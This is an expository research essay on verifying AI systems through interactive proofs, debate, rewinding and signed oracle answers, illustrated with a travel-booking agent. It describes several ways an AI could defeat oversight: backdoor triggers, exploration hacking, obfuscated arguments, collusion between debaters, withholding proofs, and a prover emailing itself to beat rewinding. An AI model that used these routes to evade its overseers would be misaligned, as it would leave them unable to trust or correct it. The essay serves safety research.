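The seller may have better access to data than the verifier. In one setting, the seller can ask for the right answer to any example it chooses, while the verifier sees only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* constructs protocols for certain classes of Boolean functions, which turn a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) reports that Mutreja and Shafer extended the idea to more general statistical algorithms. These are much simpler than a large language model, and the guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the examples.

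An average also doesn't show which cases fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that a safety claim has to rule out failures, so the 0.1 per cent of cases that a system gets wrong are more informative than a score of 99.9 per cent. A failure that is very rare under *D* may still be easy for an attacker to cause, as with the model that misbehaves when it sees two secret primes. Rare failures also add up over many decisions. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one catastrophic error per billion decisions, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days.

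### A stated training procedure

Training is a computation, so anyone with the code, the data, the random numbers and enough computers could repeat it and check that the weights match, apart from differences in rounding. The developer could make this unnecessary by supplying a proof that it ran the computation correctly. Training consists of many steps in sequence, but each step contains an enormous number of operations that can run in parallel. A doubly-efficient proof could therefore save the verifier most of the work, although she would still have to read the training data. Producing the proof would take the developer a lot of computation, but not the exponential amount required of the prover who counts violations.

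Such a proof could show that nobody had added secret examples or edited the weights after training, but not that the published data contained nothing harmful. A dishonest developer could also train 1,000 versions with different random numbers, choose the one that served its purposes, and give a valid proof of how it had trained that one.

The larger problem is that the procedure doesn't reveal what the network learned to pursue. Agarwal cites a video game experiment in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agents learned to run to the end instead of looking for it. A flawless proof of their training history would not have revealed this. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann concludes that finite feedback can strongly steer a model's behaviour but can't guarantee that the model learns the intended objective.

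### An internal objective

A claim about a network's internal objective has to say what would happen if somebody changed it. Suppose researchers think that one component of the travel agent stores what it is trying to minimise. Flight A costs 200 euros and has two changes, and flight B costs 300 euros and has none. If the researchers set the component to "price", the agent should book A, and if they set it to "changes", it should book B. Let *f*(*x*, *v*) be the agent's booking on input *x* with the component set to *v*, and let *g*(*x*, *v*) be the booking that best serves *v*. The claim is that

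*f*(*x*, *v*) = *g*(*x*, *v*)

for every *x* and *v*. One pair that breaks the equation refutes the claim, so if *f* and *g* are both code that runs in polynomial time, this is another coNP statement. It can be as hard to check as the claim about forbidden outputs.

Interpretability researchers could supply evidence by testing many pairs. A developer could supply a proof more easily if it designed the component itself and made sure that the rest of the system got its objective only from that component.

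What counts as a component in an ordinary trained network is unclear. If you swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function. A layer of 32 neurons can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders without changing that function. So a claim about "neuron 7" is meaningless unless it also describes what that neuron does and how it connects to the others.

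Agarwal uses this symmetry to argue that behaviour doesn't determine internal goals. An early version of the paper makes the stronger claim that two systems with identical outputs on every input can differ in how well they stay aligned under new conditions. But two such systems would also give identical outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and the paper's evidence, including the coin experiment, concerns systems that behave alike only in training. The revised paper omits this argument and relies on two others.

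Even when the equation holds, somebody has to be able to compute *g*. That is easy when the goal is the lowest fare, but nobody has a program that computes which booking best serves "the interests of the staff".

### The goal that best explains behaviour

One way to measure how well a goal explains behaviour is to see how much it improves a forecast. Suppose the travel agent chooses between two flights on each of 100 mornings and picks the cheaper one 90 times. A forecaster who knows nothing about its goal gives each flight 50 per cent, and would need 100 bits to record the choices. If she assumes that the agent picks the cheaper flight 90 per cent of the time, she can record them in about 47 bits. In general, if the agent follows the goal with probability *p*, the goal saves

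1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per choice. This is 0 for an agent that picks at random and 1 for an agent that always follows the goal.

Anyone with the records and a short list of goals can compute the savings for each goal and see which does best. If the list is too long to search, a prover could in principle help, as in PAC verification, because the claim that no other goal does better resembles the comparison made there.

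But a goal predicts nothing until you also assume how the agent pursues it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this precise by treating a policy π as the product of a goal *R* and a planner *p*, which turns goals into policies, so that π = *p*(*R*). At least three combinations fit a travel agent that always books the cheapest flight:

- It wants low fares and always chooses the flight that serves its goal best.
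- It wants high fares and always chooses the flight that serves its goal worst.
- It has no goal and follows a fixed rule that picks the lowest number in the fare column.

All three descriptions produce the same bookings on every possible morning, so more data can't separate them. Preferring the simplest one doesn't settle it either. Reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner turns the first description into the second and makes the program only a few characters longer. The third is at least as short as the first.

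The verifier therefore needs more than the agent's behaviour. She could assume that the agent is competent, which rules out the second description, or she could read the planner in the code, as Deep Blue's programmers could. Even then, the goal only explains what the agent has done so far, and the agent might act differently once it believes nobody is watching.

### What the impossibility results assume

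Several papers conclude from mathematical results, such as Rice's theorem (1953), that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. Rice's theorem concerns properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. For any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

For example, if a checker could determine whether any given program ever books a flight above 500 euros, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture. We would give it a program that searches for a counterexample to the conjecture and books a 600-euro flight if the search ends. Since any other program could replace the search, the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

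Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that exhaustive search can settle a safety property for one fixed, finite system, although the search may take far too long, but argues that a self-modifying AI needs a certificate for whatever it turns into next. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so none can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. A company that runs one model on one kind of computer doesn't need a certificate that broad.

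For self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety status. The proof assumes that the rewriting process turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a process that keeps the old program unless the new one comes with a valid proof of safety, though such a process also rejects many real improvements. A claim that can be proved with sum-check doesn't need a general AI to check it, because the verifier needs only simple arithmetic and random numbers. Such claims are exceptions to his argument that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would then need its own.

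Yao proves that verifying perfect safety in finite systems is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP. Yao takes a logical formula with *m* variables and builds a policy that acts safely on assignments that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is perfectly safe only if every assignment makes the formula true.

The proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number of variables, although Yao holds that the difficulty extends to error rates above zero, including the one-in-a-billion rate that people might demand of a powerful system. That rate is below 2⁻ᵐ only if *m* is 29 or less, and a computer can then check every input, since there are at most about 537 million. With more variables, the proof doesn't apply to that rate, and about three billion tests on random inputs with no errors would support the claim that a system meets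 it.

Yao justifies looking at the worst case by arguing that a capable system will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input. But coNP-completeness describes the hardest systems to check, and developers can choose to build one that is easier to check.

Yao also claims that safe networks have measure zero among all networks, which would mean that training almost never finds one. But the proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. Under that assumption, a network with more margin than it needs stays safe when its weights change slightly, so safe networks don't have measure zero. In Yao's own sample of 50,000 random policies, about 186 met the safety threshold.

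In Agarwal's trilemma, a verification procedure can have any two of three properties, but not all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it certifies every aligned system) and speed (it finishes in polynomial time). Exact solvers give up speed, but are practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. Interval methods give up completeness, and statistical tests give up soundness. A developer can do without completeness, since she needs a certificate only for her own system.

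Part of Agarwal's argument also assumes that a fast verifier learns about a system by trying a finite number of inputs. That is true of a verifier that can only query the system, but one that has the code may be able to prove something about all its inputs at once. For example, a proof of a few lines shows that insertion sort correctly sorts any of infinitely many possible lists.

Another kind of argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which Legg also used in his proof about predictors. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes an input, the system's output and the policy it must obey as a single string *x*. He proves that for large enough *n*, a sound formal system can't prove the statement "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*". If it could, a short program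 could search through all proofs until it found one and then print *x*, which would contradict the claim that *x* has complexity above *n*.

A safety check doesn't have to prove that *x* is complicated. The obstacle lies in that proof, so Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the complicated cases that comply doesn't follow. Suppose the travel agent books a flight for 480 euros and attaches the results of a million coin tosses to the receipt. It may be impossible to prove that the receipt is complicated, but anyone can see that the price is below 500 euros.

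What the sound results rule out is a general procedure that gives the right answer for every system. They leave room for a proof about one system that somebody has designed to be provable. For example, the manager might want to know that commissions never influence the agent's choice. Formally, for every two inputs *x* and *x*′ that differ only in the commissions,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′).

For an arbitrary network, this is a coNP statement and may be very hard to check. But if an engineer writes a small program that deletes the commissions before passing the fares to the network, the proof takes one line, however large the network is. She would still have to consider whether the network learned in training which airlines usually pay commissions.

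Narrow guarantees of this kind can also depend on conditions that often fail. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes machine-checked certificates for separate parts of a system built around a language model. One certificate concerns how sensitive the model's numerical representation of a text is to edits. It requires a condition that held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries, so it gives the verifier no guarantee for most of those queries.

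### A proposal from 2021

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) is an early attempt to apply interactive proofs to AI systems more capable than people. It answers Yampolskiy's unpredictability argument by pointing out that such proofs already assume a verifier weaker than the prover. To use one, people would have to choose a property such as value alignment, find a way to represent it and a proof method that suits the representation, and have a suitable source of random numbers.

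One of its representations assigns a prime number to each permitted axiom or rule, and a behaviour's number is the product of the primes for the axioms and rules it uses. Suppose 2 stands for "a member of staff asked for this trip", 3 for "the fare is under 500 euros" and 5 for the rule that combines reasons into a booking. A booking that uses both reasons and the rule has the number 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Under the proposal, a behaviour is forbidden if its number shares no factor with the permitted primes.

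That test is too weak. If 7 stands for "the airline pays a commission", a booking based on the request and the commission gets the number 2 × 5 × 7 = 70, which passes because it shares 2 and 5 with the permitted list. The verifier could fix this by dividing out all the permitted primes and rejecting the number if anything other than 1 is left. Making sure that the number describes what the system did is much harder, because a network doesn't label its actions with primes, and a dishonest system could label a booking 30 when the correct number was 70.

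The proposal also includes testing randomly chosen behaviours and reducing the chance of error to something like 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Repeating a random test can make the chance of error that small for one behaviour, but it doesn't check the behaviours that the verifier didn't choose. If one behaviour in a million is forbidden, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one.

A more promising part of the proposal checks whether somebody has tampered with a system's control program by comparing it with a stored reference copy. It assumes that both are read-once branching programs, which are flow charts that look at each input at most once on any path. If two such charts have 30 yes-or-no inputs and differ on only one combination of them, testing a random combination will reveal the difference about one time in a billion. But if the verifier turns both charts into polynomials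 and evaluates them at random numbers modulo 101, a single test will reveal it about 74 per cent of the time.

In the proposed procedure, the prover evaluates both polynomials, so a dishonest prover could falsely report equal values. The verifier should evaluate them herself, which is quick. Neural networks aren't read-once, because many neurons use the same input. The check also shows only that a program still does what an approved copy does. According to the article, people can't yet state ethical axioms precisely in general, and its methods are necessary but not sufficient for human safety.

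### Whether the target is well defined

Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that this lack of precision has causes beyond the lack of a formula. People have to decide what an AI system should be aligned with, find out what the people concerned want and what the system's actions will cause, and deal with changes in the answers. In the travel agent's case, the finance department wants low fares and the staff want fewer changes. The manager may not know how much a missed connection would matter to a client. And if the agent keeps booking early flights, the staff may start arranging early meetings, so the agent's choices change the preferences by which the staff judge it. Großmann calls this performative target shift.

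He also warns against deciding what people intended after seeing the outcome, since almost any harm can then count as misalignment. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, this might reasonably have counted as aligned. If transformers caused severe harm decades later, the same action would count as misaligned under a standard based on consequences.

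These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone will write a complete formula for human values, and therefore that a proof could ever fully establish "this system wants what we intend". Großmann accepts, however, that people can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions, and his point about hindsight is a reason to write the specification down beforehand. The manager can require that commissions never affect a booking even if the finance department and the staff disagree about what makes a good trip, but nobody can prove that the agent is choosing good trips until they agree on that, at least for the moment.

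## Checking claims that depend on human judgement

Suppose the finance department and the staff agree to let one experienced colleague decide what counts as a good trip by accepting or rejecting each itinerary. She is an oracle because nobody, including her, can write down the rule she uses.

This breaks sum-check at its last step. In the earlier example, the verifier finished by working out *g*(5, 7, 10) itself. Suppose the formula includes *J*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the judge accepts a trip and 0 if she rejects it. *x* is 1 if the trip starts before six in the morning, and *y* is 1 if it involves two changes. The judge can answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1. But the verifier needs *J*(5, 7), which she can't provide because no trip has *x* = 5 and *y* = 7.

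Mathematicians can give *J*(5, 7) a value by extending the function beyond 0 and 1:

*J*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*J*(0, 0) + (1 − *x*)*y* *J*(0, 1) + *x*(1 − *y*)*J*(1, 0) + *xy* *J*(1, 1).

At (5, 7), the four answers have weights 24, −28, −30 and 35. If the judge rejects only early starts with two changes, the result is −34, or 67 modulo 101. A different answer to any one of the four questions would change the result, so the verifier has to ask them all. If the judge's answer depended on 30 yes-or-no features of a trip, the verifier would have to ask more than a billion questions. The prover could supply the result instead, but the verifier could not check it.

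The company could train a model to imitate the judge and, since the model is code, use sum-check on it. But the proof would cover only the model's verdicts, and someone would still have to measure how often they match the judge's.

### Results that hold for any oracle

A result relativises if it still holds when all the parties can query the same arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. If the oracle's answers are random, there are PSPACE claims that a single prover can't prove to a polynomial-time verifier.

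Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as claiming that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team offers this as a heuristic. It hasn't defined "non-relativising" precisely, and somebody may find a useful exception. The heuristic applies only when a person, or something equally opaque, does the checking. If a program can check the answers, non-relativising methods such as sum-check are still available.

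Relativising also isn't enough to make a result useful. An oracle that everyone shares represents human intuition and its limits, but an AI system may have hunches of its own that it can't justify step by step. Researchers need a second oracle to represent those hunches.

### One bad booking in 10,000

No protocol with a single prover works efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved this for a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and gives the same answer if asked again. For some computations of *t* steps, the number of questions the verifier has to ask the oracle grows in proportion to *t*, so the verifier saves little over doing the computation itself. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange messages over many rounds and the protocol only has to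 be secure against provers with limited computing power.

The travel agent's bookings illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose a prover claims that the judge would accept all 10,000 of this year's bookings, but the judge would actually reject one, and her other answers give no clue to which one.

1. The prover pretends that she would accept that booking too, and otherwise does what an honest prover would do.
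2. If she really would accept all 10,000, an honest prover would send exactly the same messages, and the verifier would have to accept them.
3. The messages therefore can't reveal the lie. The verifier will notice it only by asking the judge about that particular booking.
4. If the verifier asks about 100 bookings, its chance of noticing is 1 per cent.

A human judge is more predictable than a random oracle. If she accepts an itinerary at 300 euros, she will presumably accept the same one at 290. Some kinds of structure help the verifier a great deal. For example, Chen and colleagues have a protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, in which the verifier asks only one question. Anyone can convert a database into such an oracle because all its entries are available, but a person's judgements can't be converted this way because they aren't all available.

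Researchers have found several ways round the theorem, each of which needs an extra assumption. For a computation that uses 10,000 of the judge's answers, they compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Questions the verifier asks the judge | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1 | One of two equally able provers argues for the truth |
| Robust computation | About 90 in a simple case | A wrong result would need many false answers |
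| Rewinding | About as many, with less other work | The same, and the prover has no outside memory |
| Signed answers | None | A trustworthy signer has already answered all 10,000 |

### Two provers who compete

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 and proved that DEBATE = PSPACE. This means that a polynomial-time judge can correctly decide any PSPACE claim if the two debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

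Their result relativises because the debaters can play out the claim directly. To settle whether the first player can force a win in the city-naming game, one debater plays first, the other plays second, and the judge checks who won. If the claim is true, the first debater can win whatever the other does, and if it is false, the second can. If someone changed the rules so that a person decided whether the last city was "interesting", the judge would need to ask that person about only one city, and the debaters would not need to express that person's judgement as a polynomial.

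AI models don't have unlimited computing power, so Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed doubly-efficient debate, in which honest debaters need only polynomial time. For the 10,000 bookings, one debater claims that the judge would accept them all, and the other names the one she would reject. She checks only that booking, which settles the debate. The second debater does the search that made the task so laborious for a verifier with one prover. But to do it without asking her 10,000 questions, the debater must predict her answers well.

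Chen and colleagues object that debate depends on both models having the right incentives and equal abilities, and on one of them being truthful. Training is supposed to reward truthfulness, which works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Two copies of the same model might also cooperate against the judge.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

False arguments can be hard to refute. In an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020, neither debater has enough computing power to find the flaw. Suppose a debater argues that a network has no hidden interest in commissions because none of its 1,000 groups of neurons represents them. The opponent may have good reason to think this is wrong without knowing which group to point to. It can't win if the rules require it to name a flawed step, but if it can win just by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, it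 could defeat sound arguments this way too.

Claims about goals are especially vulnerable to this problem. To show that the model triggered by two secret primes is dangerous, an opponent would have to produce the primes. Even an opponent as capable as the model can't do that if neither it nor the model can find them.

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without locating the mistake. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.7 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 5 per cent. The designers chose rewards intended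 to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

The protocol needs the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps is very unstable. It has about a 37 per cent chance of being right if each step has a 99.9 per cent chance, but about a 90 per cent chance if each step has a 99.99 per cent chance. Few people or models could reliably tell 99.9 per cent confidence from 99.99 per cent.

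According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable, so instability makes it less useful but doesn't make it accept false claims. The argument about 1,000 groups of neurons is unstable. Showing that a system never pursues something often takes many steps, all of which must be right, so the protocol may often give no answer about goals.

### Computations that tolerate false answers

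Chen and colleagues avoid the second prover by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. To get a wrong result accepted, the prover then has to falsify more than that fraction, and random checks will probably find a false answer.

Suppose a wrong result would require more than 5 per cent of the answers to be false. The chance that a randomly chosen answer is true is then below 0.95, so the chance that 90 random checks all miss the false ones is below

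0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099.

The verifier therefore catches the prover about 99 per cent of the time. It needs the same 90 checks whether the computation uses 10,000 answers or ten million.

Checking the answers isn't enough, because the prover might also have done the rest of the computation wrongly. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the spot-check with a proof:

1. The prover makes a list of every question the computation asks and the answer it claims the oracle would give.
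2. It proves that the computation produces the claimed output from the answers on the list. The list replaces the oracle, so this is an ordinary computation, and the verifier has to read only a few entries.
3. The verifier asks the oracle about those entries.

The proof in the second step guarantees only that the list is close to one that gives the claimed output. That is good enough if the computation is robust.

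The verifier also has to check that the prover asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the question of whether a hotel is acceptable might come up only if the judge has rejected a flight at dawn. The prover could then try to change the answer it claimed about the flight after hearing which hotel entry the verifier wants to see. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues divide the questions into levels and make the prover begin by sending a checksum (a short summary computed from the list) for each level. The verifier then works back through the levels. In the version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, the number of questions to the oracle grows with the number of levels.

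An honest prover that predicts the judge's answers instead of asking her will make some mistakes. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing 90 checks without an error. In a simple spot-check, the verifier could allow for this by checking 400 answers and accepting up to ten errors. The honest prover would then pass more than 99 per cent of the time, while a prover that gave 5 per cent false answers would pass about 1 per cent of the time.

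A claim that an agent never does something is not at all robust, because a single answer can make it false. With the 10,000 bookings, the prover has to falsify only one answer (0.01 per cent), and 90 random checks would find it less than 1 per cent of the time. One of Chen and colleagues' motivating examples, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, has the same difficulty. A contract with one bad clause in 1,000 differs from a good one in only 0.1 per cent of the answers.

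Chen and colleagues reply that people can often make a task robust by adding redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. They add that human judgement is error-prone anyway, so a result that depends on a single answer wouldn't mean much. Redundancy works well when a decision depends on a few judgements. If 16 of 21 people consider a contract clause fair, a prover would have to falsify six answers, or 29 per cent, to reverse the majority.

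Redundancy doesn't work for the bookings. If five people judge each one, there are 50,000 answers. To hide a bad booking that all five would reject, the prover has to falsify three answers, which is 0.006 per cent of the total and an even smaller fraction than before. Redundancy would help if the company asked many more people about the suspicious bookings than about the rest, but the company would first have to know which ones were suspicious.

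The company could also settle for a weaker claim, for example that the judge would accept at least 95 per cent of the bookings. If she would accept only 85 per cent, the prover would have to falsify a tenth of the answers to make the claim look true. But the verifier could estimate the share she would accept by asking her about a random sample, without the prover's help.

### Rewinding the prover

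*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for robust computations that relies on the overseer's ability to return a model to a saved state, so that it remembers nothing she asked it after the save.

Suppose the prover has a long proof in its memory and the verifier wants to read a few places in it. A dishonest prover could make up each entry to fit the questions it had heard so far. If the verifier rewinds the prover to the same state before every question, the prover's answer at place 40 can't depend on whether the verifier has asked about place 12. This fixes its possible answers in advance, as if it had handed over the whole proof. Rewinding does this for every answer, whereas a second, isolated prover checks only one at a time.

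The method needs no cryptography, so it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI systems are making cryptographic assumptions less certain. They mention results discovered by AI, still under review, that would lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on photographs of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that used only six pixels of a picture and identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the picture showed, say, a 7. The largest version made 2²⁶ queries, or about 67 million. The verifier made a median of about 76 at all sizes, and its chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion.

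The verifier needed only 76 checks because the votes were lopsided. A prover typically had to falsify about 31 per cent of the answers to change the result, and the chance that 76 checks would all miss the false answers is 0.69⁷⁶, or less than one in a trillion. If falsifying 5 per cent had been enough, the verifier would have needed about 555 checks for the same guarantee.

Asking fewer questions didn't save time on small computations, because checking the proof also takes work. The verifier was faster than doing the whole computation only for computations with about seven million questions or more. At 67 million, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The classifier's answers were already stored in a table, so each took almost no time to look up. With a person or a large model as the oracle, checking would save time on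 much smaller computations.

Guan and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, using 50 pictures for which the vote was reasonably robust. They note that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could ask about a random sample of the views without a prover. The protocol is needed when the computation does more with the answers or uses them to choose later questions.

Soundness fails if a dishonest prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. Suppose the travel agent is the prover and can still send email. It could send "they asked about place 12" to an outside account, read the message after the verifier rewinds the agent, and adjust its next answer. The verifier therefore has to cut the prover off from the internet, shared files and other models. A human judge could also serve as outside memory. In the theory, an oracle is a fixed function, but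 a person remembers what the prover asked her before the rewind, and that may affect what she tells it afterwards.

Even with perfect isolation, the computation still has to be robust, so rewinding doesn't help to find the one bad booking in 10,000.

### Signed answers

Signed answers do work for that case. In the protocol from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the oracle attaches a digital signature to each question and answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

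The prover collects the signed answers and proves that, in its record, the computation gives the claimed output with these answers and all the signatures are valid. Checking the record is an ordinary computation that never calls the oracle, so the prover can use a short argument such as Kilian's. If the judge rejected booking 6,173, the prover can't change her answer without forging her signature. The method doesn't need a second prover or a robust computation. It assumes that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint, and that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret.

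Chiesa and colleagues developed the method mainly to protect privacy. Suppose a drug company wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule passed a laboratory's toxicity test. Without signatures, the partner would have to ask the laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Chiesa and colleagues proved that some computations with a random oracle can't be verified without revealing such secrets, even if the verifier takes as long as the computation or uses a debate. With signatures, the company can prove that the test took place and keep the molecule secret. Similarly, an AI company could keep its model's answers private while proving that a panel had approved them.

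But signatures save work only for people who check the result later, not for the judge. She has to give and sign every answer that the computation uses, whereas a debater or a prover with a robust computation can predict her answers. At a minute each, 10,000 bookings would take her about 21 eight-hour working days, and a million would take more than eight years.

People also don't always give the same answer to the same question. If the judge accepts a borderline booking one time in five, a dishonest prover could resubmit it every few weeks and keep only the signed acceptance. To prevent this, the signer would have to keep a record and refuse to judge the same booking twice.

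If the claim covers everything the agent might do, rather than 10,000 bookings it has already made, the judge would need to sign an answer for every possible input. Nobody could complete the protocol, even though it would be sound.

### What else a safety case needs

All four methods establish what the judge's answers imply, but none shows that her answers are right. Buhl and colleagues show that an overseer needs more than this to rely on an AI system in their sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use).

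They imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage it, for example with false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, on questions that would take a person roughly 5 to 15 days. It might run for 12 hours and send back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company has trained it through debate and has to defend four claims:

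1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theory of debate bears mainly on the second claim. The first could fail even with perfect rules because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training doesn't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it would prefer people not to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. But they say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

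The second claim also depends on the people whose judgement the training uses. Their random errors should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't, and a debater could learn to exploit them. A debater could also exploit the fact that the judge usually sees only the last small claim in a debate. For example, "commission" might mean a cash payment in one branch of an argument but include free upgrades in another. Each claim could then be true on its own terms while the conclusion was false. Some true conclusions, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project won't work, also have no good step-by-step argument to support them.

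For the third claim, the company keeps running debates about the agent's actions and retraining the agent during use. The company also trains a version of the model to check each finished paper, and uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If a false paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each debate, it would pass three in a row once in 1,000 times, but the extra debates would add nothing if the same blind spot let it through every time. A paper can also mislead its readers even if every statement in it is true.

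The fourth claim concerns how much error the setting can tolerate. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, as though the agent had chosen the errors itself. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between rounds of retraining and is wrong in at most 1 per cent of them, the company has to plan for ten harmful actions that work together. That may be acceptable if serious sabotage would take 50 such actions, but not if it would take one.

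The safety case therefore doesn't require anyone to establish the agent's goals. An agent that wanted to sabotage the research could still meet all four conditions if debate caught it often enough and the data centre limited the damage. Buhl and colleagues also restrict the agent to questions that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased on such questions. This excludes the question of whether an agent wants what the company intends, since someone first has to judge what the company should want.

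Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. Where a single action could be disastrous, the company would also need evidence that the agent's good behaviour isn't just a way to avoid being retrained, and the researchers have only early ideas about how to get that evidence.

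## Self-certification and the prover's incentives

If the manager asks her travel agent whether it favours airlines that pay commissions, an agent that never does will say no, and so will an agent that wants to keep doing it. The answer therefore gives her no reason to change her mind. A long, reasonable explanation has the same weakness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had biased their answers.

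A proof is better evidence because a false one usually fails. In the sum-check example modulo 101, an honest proof always passes and a false one passes at most 3 times in 101. Suppose the verifier at first thinks the count is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the prover will try to prove it either way. An accepted proof then raises the odds that the count is right to at least 33 to 1. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, but she must trust the checker and the source of its random numbers.

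For the same reason, someone other than the system has to choose the claim and the checker. If the travel agent could write its own checker, it could write one that accepts everything.

### What a dishonest prover can still do

Bad motives can't help a single prover convince a sound verifier of a false claim, but they can affect which true claims it proves. Completeness means only that an honest prover could convince the verifier of a true claim, and nothing forces a prover with bad motives to do the same.

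The prover might refuse, or pretend that the proof is too hard. Honest provers also fail when they run out of computing power, so the verifier can't easily tell whether the prover is pretending. She can also ask for a proof of the claim's negation. The negation of a PSPACE claim is also a PSPACE claim, so a prover with enough computing power could always prove one of the two. If the prover proves neither, she knows that it is unable or unwilling, but not which claim is true. If it has proved 500 claims about formulas of a certain size and fails only on the one about commissions, inability is less likely.

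A prover that chooses its own claims might also prove only what suits it. The travel agent could prove that its itinerary costs under 300 euros and lands before nine, but never mention a cheaper flight that meets the same conditions. To prevent this, the manager can write the list of claims herself and reject any itinerary that comes without a proof of each one. The agent then gains nothing by withholding a proof, although she will lose some good itineraries when the agent can't or won't prove a claim.

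### Provers that work together

In debate, soundness itself depends on the debaters' motives. When one debater lies, the judge needs the other to want to win and be able to find the lie. If both debaters prefer to leave the lie unchallenged, the judge may never learn of it.

Yudkowsky has objected that plans to set AI systems against each other will stop working once the systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, without exchanging messages. Löb's theorem shows how this could happen in an idealised case where two debaters have read each other's programs, and each overlooks the other's lies if, and only if, it can prove in a theory *T* that the other will do the same.

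1. Suppose *T* proves that both debaters will overlook lies. Then *T* proves it of the second debater, so the first overlooks lies. *T* also proves it of the first, so the second overlooks lies.
2. *T* can establish step 1 from the two programs. So *T* proves that if it proves that both will overlook lies, then both will.
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* therefore proves that both will overlook lies.
4. Each debater finds this proof, given enough time, and overlooks the other's lies.

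The theorem that stops an agent from approving its successor here lets two agents trust each other.

One reply is that current models are very different from these programs, whose rules anyone can read. To predict what another neural network would do, a network would have to work it out from billions of weights, which is the same problem the overseer faces. But it might not need a proof, since two copies of the same model could each predict that the other will probably make the same choice.

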